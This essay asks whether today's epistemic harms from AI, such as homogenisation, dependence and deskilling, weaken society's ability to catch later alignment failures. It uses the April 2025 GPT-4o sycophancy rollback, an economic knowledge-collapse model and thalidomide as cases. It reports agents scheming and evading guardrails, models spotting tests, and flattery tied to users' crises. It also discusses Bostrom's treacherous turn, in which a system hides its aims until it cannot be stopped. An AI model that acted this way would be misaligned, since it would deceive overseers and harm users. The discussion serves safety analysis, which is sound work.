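# Whether today's epistemic harms weaken society's ability to catch later alignment failures

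## What it takes to catch an alignment failure

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what the people who build and use them want. An alignment failure occurs when a system acts on aims or habits that its developers and users did not intend. The term excludes misuse, such as a fraudster getting a chatbot to write a convincing email, because the bad intention is the fraudster's. An alignment failure would be a coding agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) getting around the guardrail against deleting files and destroying somebody's work, when nobody wanted it to. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports agents doing this, and uses "scheming" for cases in which the system also conceals what it is doing.

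Epistemic harm is damage to the ability of people or institutions to form accurate beliefs and correct mistaken ones. A newspaper that dismisses its fact-checkers has suffered this kind of harm even if everything in today's edition is true, whereas printing a false story is an error. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) traces such harms to persuasion by AI, to cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to a tool) and to feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on. Yang, Casper and colleagues are among those who think the damage could leave society less able to handle later dangers from AI.

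Society's ability to catch an alignment failure depends on error correction, the process by which a group finds out that it is wrong and changes course. Individuals check claims against evidence, run into counterexamples and revise their conclusions, a process that *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats as basic to human judgement. In a society, different people carry out different parts of this process. Someone may see a counterexample without understanding it, or understand it but have no authority to change anything. The worry is that AI use is already damaging parts of this process, and that society will therefore be slower to catch a seriously misaligned system when one appears.

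### Notice, diagnose, respond

To catch an alignment failure, people must notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, and respond in time. Noticing requires exposure to the system and a sense of how it normally behaves. Diagnosis requires records and technical skill. Response requires control over the system or the company that runs it.

Providers, the companies that develop and supply AI models, have more of all this than anyone else. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes providers' monitoring as a series of filters. Automatic classifiers screen conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough ones re-examine anything suspicious, and further monitors periodically check the stored logs. The filters miss a good deal. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which humans, not automatic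 monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents in general, and an alignment failure that looks like good service is presumably harder for a monitor to flag than an outage.

Evaluators independent of the provider, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often before release. Their work has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Independent researchers work with whatever becomes public. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X, and found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. They knew of nobody else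 who was monitoring such incidents across all models.

Outsiders such as users and journalists bring many AI failures to light. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 failures of AI systems of all kinds from a public database. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them (5%), while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings had brought the other 456 to light. The 5% is not an estimate of the share of all failures that companies catch, because a problem that a company finds and fixes quietly will probably never enter a public database, as Mumtaz and colleagues point out.

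Regulators are involved mainly in the response, and they depend heavily on providers to tell them what happened. Sidhu and colleagues set out the reporting deadlines in two laws. The EU AI Act gives companies between two and fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, and it defines such incidents mainly by harm that has already occurred. California's SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also covers cases where no one has been harmed yet but a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, provided that this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

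Diagnosis is the step that the fewest people can carry out. An investigator needs logs of what the system did and what permissions it had, and a history of the design decisions behind it. When a model runs on the provider's own computers, the provider holds nearly all of this. A user who posts a strange reply can show that something is wrong but can't find out why.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

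In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whatever they said. As a joke, somebody asked it about opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and it saw potential in the plan (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This was a crude alignment failure, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy and no user had to trick the model into it. It reached a great many people, as ChatGPT had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

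The update had generally done well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI also had some tests for faults in the model itself, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version. The users who got the new version liked it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for it in 2022.

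Human testers did somewhat better. Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced staff spend time with the new model, a procedure it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. The company relied on the user data and launched anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By OpenAI's account, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside the company had correctly identified the problem before launch, and the company still released the model.

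The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once, and by the following Wednesday several journalists who wanted to write about it had contacted Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend and by Sunday accepted that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours and completed the withdrawal about five days after the rollout began.

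The response therefore came before the full diagnosis. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a public statement that Willison found "relatively thin". It published a fuller explanation on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early view was that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Outsiders could have guessed at a similar cause, but only OpenAI could inspect how the model had been trained.

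The five-day repair was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for such things as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress. The two reporters eventually found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died.

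GPT-4o's crudest flattery lasted days, but a milder version remained the default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced the model with the less flattering GPT-5. Users protested, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised paying customers that the old model would return ("ok, we hear you all on 4o", in a post that Willison recorded). OpenAI (2026) set its retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, by which time 0.1% of users still chose it each day. In June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records that included those on sycophancy.

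### Three suspected harms

People who consult the same few models may come to share ideas, methods and judgements. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that this homogenisation could produce "monocultures" with favoured ways of framing problems and evaluating evidence. Homogenisation would mainly make alignment failures harder to notice. The users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering model, and the complaints came from people who reacted differently. If everyone's taste had drifted towards that of the test group, there might have been few complaints. Homogenisation could also make failures harder to diagnose, if investigators who have all learned from the same models think of the same explanations.

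Dependence on a few providers would make alignment failures harder to diagnose and respond to. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists among its concerns the concentration of authority in model providers and new forms of opacity in decision-making. An institution that rents its AI from one company and has kept no other way of doing the work cannot inspect the system or easily switch it off. OpenAI touched on this dependence when it wrote of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance". The protest of August 2025 is a mild example of how dependence can hinder a response, since objections from some paying customers were enough to bring back a model the company had already replaced. A hospital that depended on a replaced model would have stronger grounds for objecting.

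The remaining harm that might weaken detection is deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. Deskilling would most affect diagnosis, which is skilled work that takes years to learn, and the kind of noticing that relies on practised judgement. The staff who found the April update slightly off had long experience of how the chatbot should sound, and they noticed something that did not show up in the company's metrics.

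### What the answer turns on

None of this yet establishes that society is becoming worse at catching serious alignment failures. That depends on four questions.

1. Are the harms real and lasting? Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. A loss like that might be permanent, or a few weeks of practice might reverse it, and Bengio and colleagues say that the shortage of long-term evidence makes it hard to tell short-term adaptation from lasting change. Acemoglu et al. (2026) locate part of the disagreement in whether information from AI complements human learning or substitutes for it. If it complements learning, better AI should make people's own efforts more productive; if it substitutes, better AI will increasingly discourage them from learning at all.

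2. Do the harms reach the people who do the catching? Students may all write the same essay while the few hundred specialists who study misaligned models go on disagreeing with one another. On the other hand, ordinary users were the ones who forced the issue in April 2025, and the specialists are not sealed off either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes leading companies delegating a growing share of their own research and development to AI agents.

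3. Do failures leave time for correction? GPT-4o did nothing to hide its flattery, and OpenAI could undo the update. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that an emergency involving a scheming system might require information within hours or even minutes, far faster than the legal deadlines. Noticing can itself take days: OpenAI says that it learned of an attack by its own experimental agents in July 2026 only when the victim reported it, according to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If the dangerous failures are sudden, the health of a society's slower institutions will make little difference to the outcome. If they build up over months, it could make a great deal.

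4. Do institutions fail for lack of knowledge, or for other reasons? The two accounts of the vibe check point in different directions here. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Where that is the pattern, protecting people's ability to form accurate beliefs would do little by itself, and the remedy would have to change who can stop a launch and what it costs them to do so.

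## The view that today's epistemic harms raise the later danger

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, from existential risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely or leave people less able to respond to one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, give the example of a war between great powers. The war itself might not threaten humanity's survival, but it could push governments to build and use nuclear or biological weapons. Those who think today's epistemic harms raise the danger from later AI systems treat those harms as a risk factor.

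A risk factor can matter a great deal without making any AI system behave worse. Suppose ten serious alignment failures occur and society catches nine in time. If weaker error correction reduces that to eight, twice as many failures go uncaught. The same loss matters less where detection is already poor, since catching two failures instead of three raises the number uncaught only from seven to eight. The view is therefore strongest for the kinds of failure that society is now good at catching. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century, and if the risk is that high, even a modest proportional increase is large.

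### From social media to misaligned AI

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote before the release of ChatGPT and were thinking mainly of search engines and social media. Feeds that maximise the time people spend on a site favour content that makes them angry, which polarises them and helps misinformation spread. Deepfakes add convincing false evidence and let people dismiss true evidence as fake. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think all this weakens humanity's collective decision-making, especially in emergencies where the outcome depends on what the public does. In a pandemic, for example, governments have to act competently, and enough people have to trust them to accept quarantine, masks and vaccines.

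Their brief discussion of misaligned AI rests on a different worry, that states or companies racing to build powerful systems will cut corners on safety. They draw no direct link between a damaged information ecosystem and misaligned AI, but there is an indirect one through politics. A polarised legislature struggles to pass laws on pressing problems, including AI, and people who distrust institutions may ignore their warnings. Epistemic harm to ordinary people could therefore weaken the response to an AI emergency even if specialists' judgment was unaffected. Because legislation is slow, the damage would fall mostly on preparations that a country needs to have in place before the emergency starts, such as reporting duties and powers of inspection.

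### Catastrophes that build up

Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the AI version of this idea the decisive hypothesis, in which the danger is an abrupt, enormous event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources people need to live. Kasirzadeh contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

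Epistemic harm would lower the chance that somebody foresees and prevents a decisive event. In an accumulative catastrophe, it would be one of the disruptions and would also reduce the size of the failure that society can survive. If a misaligned system took down a payment network for a week, a country whose citizens believed official instructions would get through it much more easily. But Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet use the hypothesis to judge how near a particular society is to collapse.

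Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar scenario into the claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will interact to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales defends these claims only as plausible enough to deserve further study. He also assumes that change will be slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent will pursue its goals without limit. Those assumptions rule out a sudden takeover by a misaligned system. So the polycrisis argument gives a reason to worry about interacting harms, but it doesn't show that they would weaken the defence against a takeover.

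*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any takeover. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour. A state has much more reason to give its citizens a say when it depends on taxes from their wages than it would if it depended on taxes from AI profits. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, both kinds of influence weaken. The systems also affect one another, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to shape policy and public opinion. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them.

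Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that could happen without any AI system disobeying its developer, and they say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. This problem is broader than an alignment failure, but their reasons for doubting that people would notice and stop it also bear on whether people would catch an alignment failure. They argue that rapid economic growth could hide the loss of influence, and that states with AI-assisted power over culture could make it harder for people to coordinate. AI systems would also work too fast and on too large a scale for close human oversight, and companies that insisted on such oversight would lose business to companies that didn't.

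They also expect what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop building human skills that they think AI will soon replace. This could leave fewer investigators well before AI can do their work. A student who might have become an expert on software failures in ten years has to decide now whether the training is worth it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) connects deskilling to the same gradual loss of human participation. It treats deskilling as itself a form of misalignment, because a system optimised to be helpful today may undermine its users' abilities over the years.

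### Three mechanisms and how they combine

Yang and colleagues, thirty authors including Kasirzadeh and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, apply this kind of reasoning directly to people's ability to know things. They describe three mechanisms. The first, persuasion, covers both deliberate manipulation for political or economic ends and unintended harm, such as sycophancy. The second is cognitive offloading to AI, which they consider qualitatively different from what earlier technologies made possible. An example from Kulveit and colleagues suggests why. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves its user to decide when and how to apply it, whereas AI systems can increasingly do both. The third mechanism, feedback, also occurs among AI systems themselves, and Yang and colleagues say it may eventually lead to fragmentation as well as homogenisation.

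They think that the mechanisms probably amplify one another. For example, somebody who has stopped reading original reports and relies on a chatbot's summaries is less able to notice a slanted summary. If they repeat it online, it may end up in the training data of the next model, whose summaries then lean a little further the same way. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models part of this loop mathematically, combining cognitive offloading with model collapse, the degradation that can occur when models train on the output of other models. In that model, the feedback can improve the whole system, hold it steady or degrade it, depending on how heavily people rely on AI, so a feedback loop is no reason to expect decline unless reliance is also high.

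Yang and colleagues conclude that humanity's ability to handle risks, including those from AI, "may depend" on how epistemically resilient its institutions are, and that it may be critical to act before that ability erodes. They present this erosion as a risk rather than a forecast. They also say that AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people form beliefs, though they don't expect this to happen by default.

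The reason for urgency is that a country losing its ability to weigh evidence has to use that same ability to discover the loss, and the longer it waits, the worse it will be at discovering it. Most other risk factors don't have this problem. A country can detect a decline in its fish stocks, for example, by counting fish.

### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument has six premises.

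1. AI use is already causing epistemic harm. (Empirical.)
2. The damage makes people worse at noticing alignment failures, diagnosing them or responding to them. (Empirical.)
3. The damage will last, or get worse, until AI systems that could cause a catastrophe are in use. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
4. Whatever AI adds to society's ability to find errors will not make up for the damage. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
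5. Some serious alignment failures will be of a kind that a society with sound error correction would catch in time and a society with damaged error correction would not. (Empirical, and a forecast.)
6. If all else is equal, anything that makes people less likely to catch a potential catastrophe in time makes the catastrophe more likely. (Conceptual.)

Conclusion: today's epistemic harms make a later AI catastrophe more likely.

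Premise 6 is the only one that evidence can't test, so most of the dispute ought to be about facts. Studies of deskilling and homogenisation bear on premises 1 and 2, but premise 2 could hold without any loss of skill. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* warns that AI may cause institutions to take in and respond to what the public tells them less faithfully. For example, if thousands of machine-written messages had buried the complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI might have taken longer to see the pattern.

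Premise 5 requires only that the quality of error correction decides the outcome of some failures. Other failures will be so blatant that any society would catch them, and some may be so fast or so well hidden that none would. The milder flattery that stayed in ChatGPT for months after the April withdrawal was plausibly in the group between these extremes, although it was far from a catastrophe. If that group is small, the conclusion is still true but hardly matters, and none of the works that make the case estimates the group's size.

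History seems to count against Premise 3 in particular, since people have adapted to many earlier technologies that did some of their thinking for them. The most careful argument for the premise comes from economics.

### How good advice could destroy shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which everyone has a decision to make and needs two kinds of knowledge to make it well. General knowledge is the same for everybody, such as how a disease works. Specific knowledge concerns the case in hand, such as one patient's symptoms. Each kind takes the form of an estimate, which is good enough if it falls within one unit of the truth. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means smaller errors. If X is the precision of a person's general knowledge, Y is the precision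 of their specific knowledge, and G gives the chance that an estimate of a certain precision is good enough, then the person can expect

payoff = a × G(X) + b × G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort

Here *a* is the value of having only the general knowledge right, and *b* is the extra value of also having the specific knowledge right. The assumption is that specific knowledge has no value by itself, since a doctor who knows a patient's symptoms but nothing about the disease can't treat it.

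In the model, the AI gives advice about the specific case, which reduces the effort people put into learning because precision has diminishing returns. For example, someone might start with a precision of 1 and be able to add 3 by studying for a day. Without AI, studying raises their chance of getting the case right from 68% to 95%. If the AI's advice has already added 3, the same study raises it from 95% to 99%. Most people would skip the study, and they would be right to, since they save a day and still decide well.

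The skipped study would also have benefited other people. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who diagnoses a rare fault. The engineer is paid to fix the company's system but also learns something about how such software fails, and a clear public explanation would help many other developers. In the model, all learning effort produces a little general knowledge like this, which the community pools and passes on. One person's contribution is too small to affect their own payoff, so nobody considers its loss when deciding how hard to study. Economists call such an effect on others an externality.

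General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases appear and software changes. From one generation to the next, its precision follows the rule

new X = 1 / (d + 1 / (X + c × N × e))

where *e* is the effort each person makes, N is the number of people who pool what they learn, *c* is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, and *d* measures how far the world has moved on. Effort pushes X up and change pulls it down.

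The decline can reinforce itself, because the benefit of studying a case is multiplied by the chance that the person's general knowledge is right. In the example above, the day's study added 27 percentage points to the chance of getting the case right without AI. It adds about 24 points to the chance of getting both the case and the general knowledge right if general knowledge is right 90% of the time, but only about 14 if it is right half the time. Each generation therefore has less reason to study than the one before, and leaves less general knowledge to the next.

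Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when its reward falls. The critical value of this response, or elasticity, is four, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. The threshold is four because, when general knowledge is nearly gone, the effort needed to preserve what remains shrinks in proportion to X squared, while the effort people choose to make shrinks in proportion to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above four, chosen effort shrinks faster than required effort and the remaining knowledge disappears. If it is below four, people make more effort than required, and even a tiny stock of knowledge grows back to a single stable level. More accurate AI lowers that level, but no finite degree of accuracy reduces it to zero.

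If the elasticity is above four and AI is not too accurate, the community settles at a high level of general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, and at none if it starts below. As AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the high level falls, until they meet at a critical accuracy. Beyond that accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge, however much it had at the start. The long-run stock of knowledge can therefore drop suddenly after a small improvement in AI.

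After general knowledge collapses, people are worse off even though the AI's advice is still accurate, because specific advice has no value without general knowledge. If what people know about their cases beforehand meets a technical condition, welfare can rise with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then fall. Close to the critical accuracy, better AI leaves people knowing less about their own cases, because they put in less effort and the better advice doesn't make up for it.

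Better pooling of human knowledge has the opposite effect. When people share more of what they learn, the same individual effort produces more general knowledge, which makes further effort more worthwhile. Pooling raises the high level, lowers the tipping point and increases the accuracy that AI can reach before collapse becomes inevitable. Unlike more accurate AI, it always improves welfare at the high level. For alignment failures, the nearest equivalent would be a public record of investigated incidents, so that engineers at one company could learn from another's findings. Pooling may currently be declining. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. They also analyze a policy of deliberately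 making the AI's advice less precise so that people keep learning, though patients seem unlikely to agree to this.

### The assumptions behind the collapse

The result depends heavily on the assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. In practice, people often do well by following advice they don't understand, as when they take an antibiotic without knowing how it works. A community that followed advice this way could lose much of its general knowledge and still make good decisions as long as the advice remained good.

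Full collapse at a finite level of accuracy also requires effort to be highly elastic, and an elasticity of four is a strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that effort may be less elastic in medicine, where required years of training set a minimum on how much people learn. If so, similar requirements for people who investigate AI systems would offer some protection, whatever happened to the general public.

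The assumption that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge already looks dated, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in protein design. When they extend the model so that AI also helps to pool knowledge or generates its own data, their main conclusions still hold as long as those data are not a perfect substitute for human learning. If AI does generate data, however, a collapse leaves some general knowledge in place.

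The model leaves out most of what matters for overseeing AI. It contains no misaligned system and nobody whose job is to check one. The AI's errors are random and centred on the truth, and its users know how accurate it is. All the people are alike, so no specialists keep learning after everyone else stops, and no provider knows more than its customers. Acemoglu and colleagues show how a society could lose knowledge, but they do not take the further step of arguing that it would then miss alignment failures.

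A small change to the model shows how that step might happen. Suppose the AI's advice becomes biased in one direction by one unit, the largest error that still counts as good enough. A user can detect this only by comparing the advice with an independent reading of the case. If the user's own reading has a precision of 4, it is typically off by half a unit and the bias is noticeable, but at a precision of 0.25 the typical error is two units, which hides the bias. Users who had studied less because the advice used to be excellent would therefore struggle to notice the change. A thousand of them could still detect it by pooling their readings, since their average would typically be off by only about 0.06 units, provided that their errors were independent and somebody was collecting the results.

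## The view that society's epistemic health matters little here

People can accept that AI use is damaging society's ability to form accurate beliefs and still doubt that this raises the danger from misaligned systems. Some think a capable misaligned system would leave no chance for correction, so society's ability to correct mistakes hardly matters. Others would rely on a small number of experts to catch alignment failures, which they think experts could do whatever the public believed. Still others think the damage is exaggerated and expect institutions to adapt to AI as they have to earlier technologies. Few people could hold all these views at once, since some imply disaster and others imply that society will cope.

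### A system that hides until it is too late

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes what he calls the treacherous turn. A system whose aims conflict with its developers' has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would shut it down or retrain it if they knew its aims. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at giving them what they want, so its record improves. Once it is too strong to stop, it no longer has a reason to cooperate and acts on its own aims without warning.

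Testing can't rule out misalignment if the system hides it well enough. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is misaligned, and it passes a thousand tests that any aligned system would pass. If a misaligned system would also pass them all, the chance stays at 10%. If it would fail one test in a thousand on average, passing them all lowers the chance to about 4%, and if it would fail one in a hundred, to almost zero. So the argument holds only if a misaligned system would hardly ever fail a test.

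Bostrom adds that a system might malfunction in a way that teaches its developers a false and reassuring lesson, then let them shut it down, if it expected them to build a successor with similar aims. He also suggests that a system might have nothing to hide at first. One built to make its sponsor happy would be charming and useful until it became clever enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

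Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, generalize the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In an online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they distinguish the time before AI could kill everyone from the time after. Methods that developers can test only in the first period have to work in the second. They compare this to testing whether a colleague would be a safe dictator by giving him pretend powers over a small town whose residents can still beat him up. They also write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" in another supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*

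*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* disputes that there is such a dividing line, objecting that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. One reply was that even if progress is gradual, methods developed through survivable failures must at some point work where a failure would be fatal. But gradual progress would at least give a misaligned system more chances to make a revealing mistake while people could still respond.

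Even if Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people still have to decide whether to build the system. In Bostrom's story they decide badly. Driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, and investigators blame the AIs' poor judgement. Smarter versions have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Anyone who still objects has to explain why earlier predictions of disaster failed. The researchers then release the system from its sandbox (an isolated test environment), after which it is too late to learn from the result.

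Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they say the open question is whether world leaders will come to believe the danger is real, and they think stopping is realistic if leaders do. They also think an early disaster would help only a society that had prepared to respond. They point out that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many experts had warned about laboratory leaks and nobody could rule one out as the cause. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that slow-moving institutions can improve only before AI progress becomes very fast. The "no time" argument therefore implies a deadline for error correction, which makes what happens before the deadline more important.

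However, the people in Bostrom's story are fairly careful. They investigate accidents, collect statistics and draw the obvious conclusion. To do better, they would have to act on an argument about future systems, against the evidence from existing ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a regulator who must forbid an interstellar delivery planned with Newton's physics because of a small unexplained anomaly in Mercury's orbit. They doubt that a realistic regulator could tell that it should refuse. A society with excellent fact-checkers and diverse opinions might also fail this test, though one whose citizens had stopped following unfamiliar arguments would presumably do worse.

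Public opinion in the United States has moved towards caution. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The wording accounts for some of the spread, since the 77% came from a question about stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", which is easier to agree to. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults also want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Even if AI use is dulling the public's judgement, most people still worry about AI.

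The computer scientist David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, goes further and says that voters want a pause on AI development itself. In the November 2026 elections, voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. But Krueger campaigns for a pause, and people may have voted against data centres to avoid higher electricity bills. He cites other polls in which Americans favour a pause, but in two polls that Hendrix compares, only 12% and 30% of respondents chose stopping over slowing down. President Trump had already rejected calls for a slowdown because, he said, the United States must stay ahead of China. The public can make data centres harder to build, but by late 2026 it had not got the national slowdown that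 most people told pollsters they wanted.

### A few specialists in the right place

On one view, it doesn't much matter if most people get their opinions from the same chatbot, as long as a few well-placed experts have good tools and the legal power to block AI systems. Aviation safety already relies on experts in this way. Few airline passengers know how metal fatigue works, and they don't need to, because the Federal Aviation Administration approves each new type of aircraft and investigators examine every crash in detail. An essay in Lawfare, written soon after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, recommends a similar combination of rules for developing, deploying and using AI.

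The best historical case for this view is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe, but never went on sale in the United States. On 12 September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market it. According to Warsh (2018), the application included glowing reports from Europe and looked routine, so the agency gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey, who had started work six weeks earlier.

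Kelsey's doubts began with the quality of the evidence. In reminiscences published by the FDA, she recalled that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies". Her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, described one section as "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Of her two fellow reviewers, the chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their surviving large doses unharmed was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

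The FDA approved an application automatically if it did not object within sixty days, which was a dangerous default. But a reviewer such as Kelsey could delay approval by listing specific deficiencies and declaring the application incomplete. One serious gap in the chemistry, the animal studies or the clinical evidence was enough. Merrell would then submit more material for another review. The burden was on the company to show that thalidomide was safe, and Kelsey held the application for more than a year while Merrell's representatives telephoned her repeatedly and, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, complained to her superiors.

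A British doctor, Leslie Florence, supplied the first specific evidence of danger. In a letter to the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960, Florence reported peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, in patients who had taken thalidomide for some time. Kelsey came across the letter while browsing the journal, which had arrived weeks late. She was already delaying the application because she had found it inadequate, and the letter gave her a much better reason to continue. Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it. European authorities already knew about the nerve damage, and Germany had made thalidomide a prescription drug mainly because of it, but the news took months to reach the FDA. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) attributes this lag to how slowly information travelled overseas at the time.

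The letter also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. FDA staff had recently learned of several drugs that harmed fetuses or newborn babies, and Kelsey had earlier studied the effect of quinine on embryos. If a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, nine months might well harm a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and offered to print a warning on the label. Kelsey recorded in a memo of 26 September 1961 that she had told Murray of her concern about the drug's "possible effect on a fetus" (quoted in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster*, 2019). She was not thinking of missing limbs, and later said the news from Germany surprised her.

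That news came from doctors who were seeing the children. Trust the Evidence's *Frances Kelsey* recounts that a German paediatrician had identified thalidomide as the cause by November 1961. He was Widukind Lenz, of Hamburg. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently suspected the drug and published a short letter in the *Lancet* that December. On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide.

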